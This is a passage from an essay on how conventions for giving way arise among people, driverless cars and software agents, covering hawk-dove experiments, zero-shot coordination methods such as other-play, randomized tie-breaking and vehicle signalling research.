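People develop such rules in experiments. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had people play a hawk-dove game continuously for two minutes at a time. When all the players belonged to one group, their behaviour settled close to the randomised equilibrium. When the same people played in two groups, they moved towards a very unequal outcome in which one group fought and the other yielded.

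In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) gave some of their 640 participants a red or blue card at random and let each see the colour of every opponent. The instructions did not mention colour. In 15 of the 16 sessions that began with a hawk-dove game, a rule favouring one colour emerged, typically about halfway through the 32 rounds.

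Colours did not have this effect when Fabbri and colleagues tried something similar with 474 people. Only one of the 15 groups with random colours showed a clear pattern. Fabbri's team redrew the colours each round, whereas players in the earlier experiment kept theirs and could see how players of each colour had behaved so far, which probably made a pattern easier to notice. In other groups, one player in each pair received the disputed tokens before the game began. These groups moved towards "the holder keeps it", especially when the holder had won the tokens in a small contest, and never towards the reverse. People seem to arrive at some rules much more readily than others, even when the payoffs are the same.

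### Cues people use

| Cue | Who usually goes first | When it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival | Whoever got there first | Both arrive together |
| Side | Often the driver from the right | They meet head-on |
| Slope | Whoever is going uphill | The street is flat |
| Size | The larger or heavier vehicle | Both are the same model |
| Room to back up | Whoever would have further to reverse | Both have the same distance to go, or queues behind them |

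In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman describes how pedestrians choose which side to walk on. On busy American pavements, they form two streams, each keeping roughly to the right. Two people who meet head-on usually veer right as well, so neither has to wait. Goffman notes exceptions, including a custom that men take the side nearer the road when passing women.

Pedestrians also make their course easy to read, a practice Goffman calls "body gloss". They glance at people three or four paving squares ahead and then mostly ignore them, unless a collision still seems likely. If it does, one pedestrian may signal a plan that gives the other a slight advantage, and the other usually accepts. Goffman based his account on observation and gave no counts, but it shows how much two strangers can settle in a second or two.

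Among pedestrians, size seems to matter less than one might expect in determining who gives way. The Psychologist reports that Alexander Knorr and his team studied walkers on a collision course and found that they settled who would give way very early. The walker who went first usually made a small adjustment, too small to prevent a collision, and the other then adjusted enough to avoid it. Some people tended to give way more than others, but this was unrelated to their height, weight, age, gender or personality.

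Some written traffic rules use the same cues. Rule 155 of Britain's Highway Code advises drivers on single-track roads to give way to those coming uphill whenever they can, and to reverse to a passing place if necessary. The 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic*, a United Nations treaty, gives heavy vehicles priority over light ones when one of them has to reverse on a steep mountain road. If the two are of the same kind, the one going downhill reverses, unless reversing is clearly easier for the one going uphill, for example because it is near a lay-by.

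When cues conflict, as when a small car arrives first but a bus is coming uphill towards it, people need a further custom to rank them. Researchers know less about how a population comes to use one cue rather than another. *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions* points out that modellers usually build a difference such as ownership into the model themselves.

### Conventions among language models

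Software agents can also form conventions without any human custom to copy. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested groups of 24 agents run by large language models (LLMs). Two agents, repeatedly drawn at random, each independently picked one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a group.

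With three of the four models tested, all the agents in a group were using the same name within about 15 rounds, where a round is enough meetings to cover the whole group. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. In a version with only two names, agents repeated a name that had just worked 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time.

Some groups developed preferences that their members had not shown alone. Agents with no history chose evenly between Q and M, but after two failures, an agent that had started with M returned to it 85% of the time, while one that had started with Q returned to Q only 45%. Small differences like this can lead a whole group to M. Testing one agent at its first meeting would not have revealed the bias.

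Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name from the rest. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn an established convention, depending on the model and the name.

We can learn little from these experiments about a single meeting between strangers. The agents' first choices were guesses, and with ten names to choose from, about nine in ten first meetings fail. The groups reached agreement because their members could fail, remember and try again. Two taxis meeting at a narrow gap are in the same position as agents at a first meeting, unless both have already learned the same convention from meetings with others.

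The naming game is also easier in one respect, because its players succeed by making the same choice, while agents meeting at a gap must make different choices and so need a cue as well as a memory. Every agent in a group also ran on the same model, unlike cars from rival companies.

### Why a machine should adopt local custom

A machine that enters a town can use the customs that people there have already learned from their failures. Suppose everyone in the town lets whoever arrives first go first, and the machine arrives first in half of its meetings. Given the losses in the chicken table, each policy the machine could choose has the following results.

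| Machine's policy | Machine's average loss | Person's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the custom | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Always yield | 7.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Always claim | 500 seconds | 502.5 seconds |
| Follow the opposite custom | 505 seconds | 505 seconds |

A machine that always yields inconveniences even the people it is meant to help. When it arrives first, people wait for it to go, as they would for anyone else, so neither side moves. This doubles the average time they lose from 2.5 seconds to 5. They might learn to go ahead of the machine, but then they would have to remember one rule for machines and another for people.

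Following custom also requires less guesswork than comparing needs, because a car can often detect who arrived first or who is going uphill, but it can't see how much of a hurry a stranger is in. And it seems fair for the newcomer to adapt. A company that brings a few hundred cars to a city of a million people can teach its cars the local habits more easily than the residents can learn the company's.

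### Misreading a custom

A machine has to identify a custom before it can adopt it. Sugden remarks that a driver in an unfamiliar country may find it hard to tell what the convention is, or whether there is one. He imagines a newcomer to Oberlin who has made four phone calls that were cut off, and who got through each time by calling back. The newcomer's experience fits both "the caller calls back" and "I call back", but the two rules differ when a call from someone else is cut off.

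A company that learns customs from recordings has the same problem. If every bus in the recordings was going uphill and every bus went first, the custom could be "buses go first" or "uphill goes first". The difference appears only when a bus comes downhill, and by then the machine may already have made the wrong choice. More recordings help only if some show a bus coming downhill.

A custom may also have exceptions that put cautious drivers at a disadvantage. Living Economics' *Right Priority* describes a Belgian rule that gave priority to drivers from the right, but only if they did not hesitate before entering the junction. A driver from the left had a reason to press on and see whether the other would hesitate, which turned the convention into a game of chicken. A driverless car that slowed down to be safe would have repeatedly lost its priority.

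### Customs that favour the bold

A custom can be stable and still be unfair. The political scientist Jack Knight criticised the idea that rules that develop without a planner tend to benefit everyone. Crooked Timber's *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (2024) explains that he treats conventions as the outcome of games in which the parties want to coordinate but disagree about how. The side that would lose less if they failed to coordinate can hold out for the rule it prefers. On a narrow street, that may be the driver of an old van who doesn't mind another scratch.

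*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) models how an unequal convention can persist for long periods, even if it is inefficient and no formal institution supports it. People may also come to see such a convention as fair. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis trace this idea to the philosopher David Hume and to Sugden, who suggest that people invent reasons for an arrangement that began arbitrarily. But those who always lose under a rule may eventually stop respecting it, which the biologist Alan Grafen called the "desperado effect".

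If drivers in a city seldom stop for pedestrians, a car that copies them will seldom stop either. A large fleet would also strengthen the custom, because its cars would follow it every time and add to the precedents that everyone else learns from. A fleet that consistently did something else might change the custom, as the stubborn agents did in the naming game. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which a committed minority of 25% was enough to do this. Either way, a company could influence who goes first in a city without a public vote.

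Defenders can reply that a machine should follow custom only within law and safety. It would then stop at crossings even when other drivers don't, and use local habits to choose between equally safe options. This limit is sensible, but it makes the view less appealing, because someone now has to decide which customs are good enough to copy.

### Whether the custom covers machines

People may not follow their own customs with a machine, even if the machine follows them exactly. A custom works because each side expects the other to follow it, and people may not expect this of a machine. A pedestrian who normally lets whoever arrives first go may step out in front of a robotaxi because she thinks it will always stop. Karpus and colleagues found that fewer people yielded to an AI than to a human in the laboratory game of Chicken, even though they expected both to yield about equally often.

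The experiment with coloured cards shows how far a visible label can change what people do, even when it is assigned at random. In a later stage, players could also cooperate. When two players of the disadvantaged colour met, they both cooperated 90% of the time. When either of them met someone of the favoured colour, they almost never did, and in 81% of such meetings one player fought and the other yielded. "Driverless" is at least as visible a label as a coloured card, and it carries far more meaning than red or blue.

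People and machines may develop a separate custom for meeting each other. In the hawk-dove game, two groups that can tell each other apart can settle on a stable rule that one yields to the other, and either group can be the one that yields. Texas legislators have required delivery robots to yield to people, but some pedestrians already step aside for the robots.

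## The view that the machine should use only what any stranger could work out

Two parties with no customs in common, such as robots from different companies that meet in a doorway on their first day at work, cannot rely on custom to decide who gives way. Researchers who study zero-shot coordination therefore look for a policy that independent designers would each reach from only a description of the situation. An agent following such a policy avoids choosing arbitrarily between equivalent options, because a stranger might choose the other one. For example, it would not adopt the rule "the northern car goes", because "the southern car goes" would work just as well.

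Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which learning method several car makers should agree on if their driverless cars will meet every day in situations nobody has foreseen. They explain their answer with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and score only if they pull the same one. A match on any of nine levers scores 1.0 point, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9.

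Agents that train together settle on one of the nine higher-scoring levers and score 1.0 every time. Agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. The tenth lever scores less, but it is the only one a stranger can single out, so two agents that both reason this way always score 0.9. Self-play would never find this answer, because the tenth lever is the worst choice for a pair that can practise together.

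Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a more practical example, in which robots on a collision course can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots that learned to swerve in separate training runs crash half the time when paired. Slowing down takes a little longer, but it has no mirror image, so strangers can each single it out without agreeing beforehand, as they can with the 0.9 lever.

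### Training with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, makes each agent practise with a partner that may have swapped equivalent things round. Write *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) for the average score when one agent follows policy *π*₁ and the other follows *π*₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest

average over *φ* of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)),

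where *φ* is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. An agent that always pulls one particular 1.0 lever now scores 1/9, because the shuffle may send its partner to any of the nine. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9, because no relabelling moves it.

Training takes four steps:

1. The designer lists the relabellings that change nothing that matters.
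2. Before each practice game, the program draws one of them at random for each agent.
3. Each agent sees and acts through its own relabelling, so one may see a street with north at the top while the other sees the same street with north at the bottom.
4. Both receive the same score, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

Suppose an engineer trains cars this way with the losses from the chicken table, and the cars differ only in which end of the street they are at. Under the rule "the northern car goes", the cars lose 2.5 seconds each when both maps are the same way up and 505 when one is upside down, for an average of about 254. If both cars always yield, each loses only 10. Other-play therefore removes the northern-car rule, but the cars have no other cue to tell them apart, so the best possible policy is the one worked out earlier for a single engineer, in which each car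 claims 0.75% of the time and loses 9.94 seconds.

The machine can use a cue if letting the other party go first would change the outcome. Suppose one car reaches the gap 3 seconds before another, and each needs 5 seconds to get through. The later car waits 2 seconds if the earlier one goes first, but the earlier car waits 8 seconds if it gives way. Two strangers can both work out that the earlier car should go first, without knowing the local custom. The same test applies to the other cues that drivers use.

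| Cue | What changes if the other party goes first | Could any stranger work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival | The total wait is longer | Yes |
| Slope | A vehicle has to stop and restart uphill | Yes |
| Room to back up | Somebody has to reverse further | Yes |
| Coming from the right | Nothing | No |
| Colour of the car | Nothing | No |

This view often favours the same party as the rule that whoever loses more by waiting should go first. But here the difference in losses matters only because both parties can work it out, and nobody has to think the result is fair.

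Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The five colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them during training. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one from another training run. Other-play raised the score with partners from other runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which cards were safe to play.

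Twenty members of a board game club then played one game of Hanabi with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. That is encouraging for a method that learns nothing from human games, although Hanabi players take turns and want the same result, unlike two drivers at a gap.

### Ties that other-play leaves open

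Hu and colleagues argued that if one designer uses other-play, the second designer can't do better than to use it too. Treutlein and colleagues found a flaw in the proof, which assumes that only one policy comes out best. They showed the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of two identical levers, over two rounds. The pair gains a point for matching and loses one for not matching, and after the first round each player sees which lever the other pulled.

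In the first round the players can only guess. If they match, they can both pull the same lever again or both switch to the other one. Either plan earns an average of half a point over the two rounds, and training with other-play may produce either. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and the average drops to minus half a point. Two robots that pass through two doorways in a row have the same problem. The one that went first by luck may expect to go first again, while the other expects to take turns.

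Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores each with the same fixed formula, and keeps the one with the highest score. In their tests, separately trained agents then coordinated almost as well as is theoretically possible. But the formula was a neural network filled with random numbers, and designers who can agree on that could just as easily agree that the northern car goes. Treutlein and colleagues therefore call their solution unsatisfactory. They suggest that designers should share only general ideas, such as preferring the simpler plan, which would favour repeating. They admit that the line between a general idea and a detail is vague.

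A visible difference between the parties doesn't always break the tie. In another of their games, only one player has an extra task at the end. Players trained with other-play learn that one particular player should change levers after a failed round, but the method gives no good reason for choosing that player. A bus and a car meeting at a gap are also visibly different, but they still need a reason for the bus to go first.

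Other-play was also designed for partners that share one score. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents with partly different interests, which guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1 and earn points for being right and for agreeing with their neighbours. When only agreement counted, an unwanted convention survived other-play's relabelling. The agents had private hints about the value, and could coordinate by all moving towards their hints or all moving away from them. Neither plan favours 0 or 1, so swapping the two numbers doesn't disrupt the convention.

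### Taking actions at face value

Strangers can also misread each other's behaviour. A driver who slows down 20 metres before a gap may be signalling "after you" or looking for a house number. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train agents not to guess at such meanings. Each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been chosen at random, but expects both players to play sensibly from now on. Such an agent would conclude only that the slowing car will arrive later.

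"Off-Belief Learning" gives the example of a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game and collect 1 point. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code, but half of them use the opposite code from the rest, so strangers score either plus 10 or minus 10. Agents trained with off-belief learning ignore the light and give up the 5 points to show the pet, which leaves them with 5 points even when their partner comes from another training run.

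Hu and colleagues proved that this method has only one solution once the designers have fixed the random player and one technical setting. The designers can then repeat the training with the newly learned policy in place of the random player, which lets agents read a little more into each other's actions. In Hanabi, agents at the fourth level of this training scored 16.76 with a partner trained to imitate human players, while agents trained with other-play scored 8.55.

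The proof requires the players to move in turn. If they move at the same time, the method can settle on either of two equally good outcomes, just as self-play can. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the moves but hiding the first player's move from the second. This works for the chicken table. The second car assumes that the first was equally likely to claim or yield, so it expects to lose 500 seconds by claiming and 7.5 by yielding. It yields, and the first car, expecting this, claims. But the designers still have to agree on which car counts as the first, which amounts to agreeing on who gives way.

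### Rewarding unpredictability

Other-play works only as well as the designer's list of relabellings. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, do without the list. During training they give agents a bonus for unpredictable choices, measured as entropy. They proved that a large enough bonus leads training to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats equivalent options alike even if nobody has listed them. The proof covers an idealised form of training. They withdrew a stronger version, which covered the noisy steps of real training, after finding a mistake in it.

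In the simplest example, a pair scores 2 if both choose the first option or both choose the second, and minus 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. They score 1 if either chooses the third. With a small bonus, agents settle on the first or second option and average 0 with strangers, but with a large bonus they settle on the third and score 1.

After training, Forkel and colleagues remove the leftover randomness by having the agent always take its most likely action. Their results in two-player Hanabi beat those of the specialised methods.

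| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (2020) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play with card prediction (2020) | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level (2021) | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Self-play with a small bonus (2025) | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Self-play with a large bonus (2025) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The agents' networks differ between papers, so the cleanest comparison is between the last two rows, where only the size of the bonus changes. That change added 9 points with strangers.

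The bonus can also prevent agents from learning a good policy. In a version of the pet game where showing the pet takes 8 points off the score, strangers still do best by showing it, which leaves a total of 2. But a large bonus makes Bob act so randomly that he might guess wrong even after seeing the pet, so Alice takes her 1 point and ends the game. Removing the randomness after training would also do harm when two cars meet at a narrow gap. If training leaves each car claiming the gap 10% of the time, a car that always takes its most likely action will always yield, and two such cars will never move.

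### Why identical agents need chance

As noted for the two Waymos, identical agents that see mirror images of one scene must make the same choice if their program has no random element. Trying again doesn't let them take different roles, because after the same first move the scene is still symmetrical and their memories still match, so every later move is the same too. Better reasoning doesn't help, because both agents reach the same conclusion at the same time. Unlimited memory doesn't help either, as *On the Self-stabilization of Mobile Robots in Graphs* (2007) shows for agents that move around a network.

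Computer scientists call this problem electing a leader among identical machines. According to *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021), Angluin showed in 1980 that it can't be solved without random choices, but can sometimes be solved with them.

The other way to break the tie is to use a difference between the machines. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (2020) examines when identical devices can elect a leader using only differences in when they woke up, much as drivers use the order of arrival. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that machines with identity numbers can choose the one with the smallest or the largest number. Two cars could compare number plates, but their makers would first have to agree on whether the car with the smaller or the larger number goes first.

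Chance requires no such agreement. Let each agent claim with probability *q* in every round until exactly one of them does. One claims and the other yields with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so the average number of rounds is

1 / (2*q*(1 − *q*)).

The average is 2 rounds at *q* = 0.5 and about 5.6 at *q* = 0.1. If a clash only wastes time, as when two slow pavement robots both start and both stop, tossing a coin each round is the fastest method. No number of rounds guarantees that the robots will get past each other, but at *q* = 0.5 they are still stuck after ten rounds in only one in 1,024 meetings.

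### The price of a clash

If it is dangerous for both agents to claim at once, they have to claim less often. When each claims with probability *q* in each round, they clash with probability *q*², and the average number of clashes before one agent gets through is *q* / (2(1 − *q*)), assuming they can carry on after each clash.

| Chance of claiming in each round | Average rounds | Average clashes per meeting |
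|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 1 in 18 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 1 in 198 |
| 0.1% | 500.5 | 1 in 1,998 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1 / (4(1 − *q*)²), which is never less than a quarter, so fewer clashes mean a longer wait. *Dynamic Wakeup under Costly Collisions* (Biswas and Young, 2026) studies devices that share a radio channel, where two simultaneous messages destroy each other. It proves that agents can't avoid this tradeoff by changing *q* from round to round on a fixed schedule. If each clash counts as *C* rounds of waiting, the average wait multiplied by the average penalty from clashes is at least *C*/4.

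If each round lasts 10 seconds and a crash counts as 1,000 seconds of waiting, or 100 rounds, the best claiming probability is close to 10%, and the cars wait almost a minute on average. If a crash counts as 100,000 seconds, the best probability falls to about 1% and the average wait rises to more than eight minutes.

Computer networks already have a standard method for taking turns at random, but it suits clashes that do little harm. Each device sends in a random time slot within a window that starts at one slot and doubles after each failure, so two devices that start together are certain to clash at the first attempt. *Softening the Impact of Collisions in Contention Resolution* (Biswas, Chakraborty and Young, 2024) shows that this method performs very badly when clashes do serious harm, and has devices start with a large window instead. Biswas and Young likewise have devices start with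 a very low probability of sending and raise it gradually.

Vehicles can limit the harm from a clash in a way that radio messages can't. If a car claims the right to go first by creeping forward half a metre, slowly enough to stop at once, two cars that both claim lose only a second or two. Each can therefore claim about half the time, and they will usually settle who goes first within a few seconds. This suits two machines better than a machine and a pedestrian, who might be alarmed by a car that starts and stops at random.

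### Agreeing by looking at the same thing

Agents can also find something to agree on during the encounter. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) is based on the human habit of joint attention, in which two people look at the same thing and each knows the other is looking. The agents train with other-play, but each also receives a map of where its partner's neural network was focusing a moment earlier. Training rewards an agent for focusing on the objects its partner is about to focus on.

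In the test that isolates the idea, two agents try to pick the same card out of five. Each sees the colours and positions shuffled differently, so "the red one" or "the one on the left" may be a different card for each agent. They have seven steps to look around before each chooses privately. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and other-play did no better, even with its own training partner. Ordinary self-play succeeded every time with its training partner but did no better than guessing with strangers, and a large bonus for unpredictability didn't help with strangers either. The joint-attention agents matched 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with strangers.

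The comparison is a little unfair to other-play, because its agents had no information about each other in this game and could only guess. But the partner's map alone isn't enough. When Benintendi and colleagues removed any one of the relabelling, the map or the training to focus on objects, success with strangers fell to chance.

They also tried two harder games. In one, agents had 50 steps to collect apples that each take two agents to lift. The joint-attention agents scored 0.446 with strangers, compared with 0.229 for self-play. In the other, a kitchen game where only one cook knows the recipe, they scored 132 with strangers, against 125 for training with the large bonus and 117 for other-play, but these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Designers can easily overlook a relabelling, as happened in an earlier team's work on the kitchen game, where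 other-play agents scored only 47. With a fixed map, the agents had developed conventions about places in the kitchen, so Benintendi and colleagues centred each agent's view on itself, which improved the score.

All the partners were machines trained by the same method, and each could see directly what the other was attending to. A taxi can't see inside another company's software, so it would have to judge attention from where a pedestrian is looking or which way a car's wheels point. The agents also used joint attention to choose the same object, whereas two parties at a narrow gap already want the same thing and have to take different roles. Benintendi and colleagues leave division of labour to future work.

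### Customs, and conventions made on the spot

A person at the ten levers would probably notice more than the payoffs, and might pull the leftmost lever and expect others to do the same. Other-play rules out using such a custom, and the loss can be large. Suppose the leftmost lever has a payoff of 1.0 and every stranger pulls either that one or the lever with a payoff of 0.9. Once more than 47% of strangers pull the leftmost lever, pulling it gives an agent the higher expected payoff, so a custom can be worth using even if only half the population follows it.

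Defenders can answer that two options are equivalent only if the parties share no knowledge that distinguishes them. In Britain, the left side of the road isn't interchangeable with the right, because drivers know to keep left. Hu and colleagues left out shared labels to study parties who can't rely on them. A designer can add known customs to the description of the situation. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving agents the conventions of human Hanabi players in plain language. The methods in this section then serve as a fallback when no custom applies. The designer still has to judge which customs the stranger knows, and if she is wrong, her machine and the stranger may both claim priority.

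The other complaint is that these agents' policies are fixed before they meet, whereas people who fail to coordinate at first often find a way within the same encounter. The 2021 paper on off-belief learning acknowledges this limitation in its own method. The complaint applies less to other-play. Players in the two-round lever game build on a lucky first match, and Seier and colleagues' agents, which can't agree on a first guess, can still reach agreement after several rounds of signalling.

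Other researchers train agents to adapt to each partner they meet. An agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) works out which group of practice partners a newcomer most resembles and switches to the response it learned for that group. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that predicts its best action from earlier games with the same partner, but a meeting at a narrow gap lasts a few seconds and leaves no such record.

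Adapting to each other doesn't help two identical cars either. Unless each waits for a random length of time, they adjust at the same moment and clash again, like the stuck agents that both switch.

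## Do signals settle who goes first

A signal could break the tie between two identical cars, and it would also help under the other views. A car that always yields could wave the other party on, one that claims priority could warn people instead of frightening them, and a driver in a real hurry could say so. Knorr's team found that pedestrians already signal with small changes of course. But between strangers, a signal works only if the receiver understands it and has a reason to believe it.

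### Signalling by moving

A car that brakes early, edges forward or backs up gives others a hint of what it will do next. Many planning programs make no use of this. They predict the paths of other cars and stay out of the way, which makes a car defensive and hard to read, according to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their own method allows for the way other drivers react to the car:

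1. The software estimates what a human driver is trying to achieve, using examples of human driving.
2. For each movement the car could make, it predicts the driver's best response.
3. It picks the movement that works out best for the car once she has responded.

In symbols, the car chooses the movement *a* that maximises

*R*_car(*a*, *h*(*a*)),

where *R* stands for reward and *h*(*a*) is the response that maximises the driver's own reward.

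In the chicken table, a driver who sees the car claim loses least by yielding. The car therefore expects to lose nothing by claiming and 5 seconds by yielding, so it would always claim if it cared only about its own time. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method as a leader–follower game. If two cars planned as leaders, both would claim.

People don't always choose their best response, so Sadigh and colleagues assume that the probability of each response is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. Suppose the reward is −0.1 for each second lost, and both cars can brake in time, so each loses only 20 seconds if both claim. If the car claims, the driver yields with probability *e*^(−0.5) / (*e*^(−0.5) + *e*^(−2)), or 82%, and the car loses 3.6 seconds on average. If the car yields, the driver goes 73% of the time, and the car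 loses 6.3 seconds on average. Claiming is still better for the car, even though it causes a standoff in nearly one in five meetings.

The car's behaviour depends on the goal its designers set. In the 2016 paper, it merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, and blocked two lanes to make her move to a third. It backed up slightly at a junction to get her to go first, though nobody had programmed this as a signal. Presumably the software predicted that she would set off once the car was further from her path. The paper's user study suggests that people respond to such movements as intended.

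A car can also move to gather information. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), the car inches forward at a junction to see whether it can go. Its planner adds a bonus for reducing uncertainty about the other driver. Suppose the software assigns a 50% probability that the driver is attentive, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car edges forward and she reacts, that probability might rise to 90%, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the bonus is 0.53. This method worked significantly better than estimating her driving style only by watching.

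The driver may be trying to influence the car as well, and Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) model this mutual influence as a game in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*. Solving the full game takes too long while driving, so their car solves a simpler strategic game and uses the result to guide its more detailed short-term plan.

But movements are easy to misread. In Austin the Cybercab reversed several times and the street stayed blocked. Braking is especially ambiguous, because a car may be slowing for somebody else. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, tested this with 30 people in virtual reality. A car approached at 30 miles per hour and braked either to let the participant cross or to join a queue at a red light just beyond them. The table shows how often participants set off while the car was still 6 to 39 metres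 away, when they had little to go by except its braking and any lights.

| Car's signal | Braking for the participant | Braking for the red light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Slowly pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

Even without a signal, people could partly tell whether the car was braking to stop for them. It braked harder when it was, which may have helped. But most people crossed at once while the car was far away, or waited until it had almost stopped, instead of relying on their judgement of the braking.

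### Lights and displays

The light band had no clear effect in that experiment, and Lee and colleagues had not told participants what it meant. Flashing headlights made people more willing to cross, even when the car was braking for the red light. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to mean "after you", although the law doesn't recognise this use. The flash worked because people already shared this custom, but it was also the most dangerous signal, accounting for 11 of the 14 collisions in the experiment. Participants became more cautious as they learned that the flash didn't always mean the car would stop for them.

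Researchers have proposed many new displays, called external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), for driverless cars, which have nobody at the wheel to wave or nod. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* and find wide agreement that displays make pedestrians quicker and more confident. But most of the experiments involved only one car, and several found that displays could distract people or prompt them to cross too early. *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments* reports a follow-up experiment in which every participant was willing to cross in front of a car with a green light, a robot sign and a countdown.

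Others doubt that cars need displays. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which pedestrians decided whether to cross mainly by a vehicle's speed, distance and motion. It also cites an argument by Moore and colleagues that removing the driver creates no gap in social interaction for a display to fill. The paper's baseline for judging displays is a car without one, which brakes, stops and rocks back slightly.

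A display that makes people more willing to cross is dangerous if it is wrong. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had 60 people each make 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator. They explained beforehand that a pulsing light band meant the car was yielding. For 36 crossings this was always true, and people stepped out earlier when the light was on. On the 37th, the light came on but the car kept going at 30 miles per hour. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 were on the road as it passed. The light was then reliable for 12 more crossings before it failed again, with 5 people on the road.

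These participants knew what the light meant and had seen it work many times, so the result shows how people may behave once they are used to displays. With the losses used earlier for the street crossing, the light alone justifies stepping out only if it is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. People who also watch whether the car is slowing can manage with a much less reliable light, but about a third of the participants didn't check in time.

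The light can mislead people even when it works properly. A car may switch it on for a pedestrian further down the road, and everyone who sees it may think it is for them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching people that the message may be for someone else. That could help regular commuters, but small children and tourists would probably not learn this.

Ye and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which one pedestrian sees messages from several cars. In virtual reality, 45 young adults crossed two lanes of automated cars. Some cars displayed instructions ("Walk" or "Stop") and others displayed their own actions ("Braking" or "Driving"). In the most hazardous case, the cars in the far lane had a display and were yielding, while those in the near lane had no display and weren't yielding. "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 participants, and "Braking" misled 5. Participants still rated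 the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions.

Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both waiting and looking at the near lane, so these counts do not measure collisions. The waiting times support the concern about several messages at once. Without displays, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. Displays in one lane cut the average to between 7.6 and 9.5 seconds, but displays in both lanes raised it to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds.

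It is safer for a car to signal what it is doing than to tell pedestrians what to do. A "Braking" signal is true for everyone who can see the car, but "Walk" may be good advice for one person and dangerous for another. With "Braking", however, pedestrians have to work out for themselves whether they can cross.

### Messages between software agents

Two machines could exchange much more detailed messages than a light can convey. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two LLM agents bargain over road space, one representing all the automated vehicles on a road and the other all the human-driven ones. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025.

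In each round, each agent wrote down a private bid, the share of the road it was aiming for, and a private note. It then made a public bid with a message to the other agent. If the public bids added up to 100% or less, each side got its public bid, and any remainder went unused. If not, they tried again, for up to five rounds. Every extra round cut the value of the outcome by 10%. If they never agreed, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic.

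The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a fair division, and ran 135 negotiations for each combination. The results below are for agents that also received general information about traffic and safety.

| Agents' goals | Reached agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 32% | 3.8 |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 55% | 2.8 |
| Only the automated side fair | 84% | 1.8 |
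| Both fair | 99% | 1.1 |

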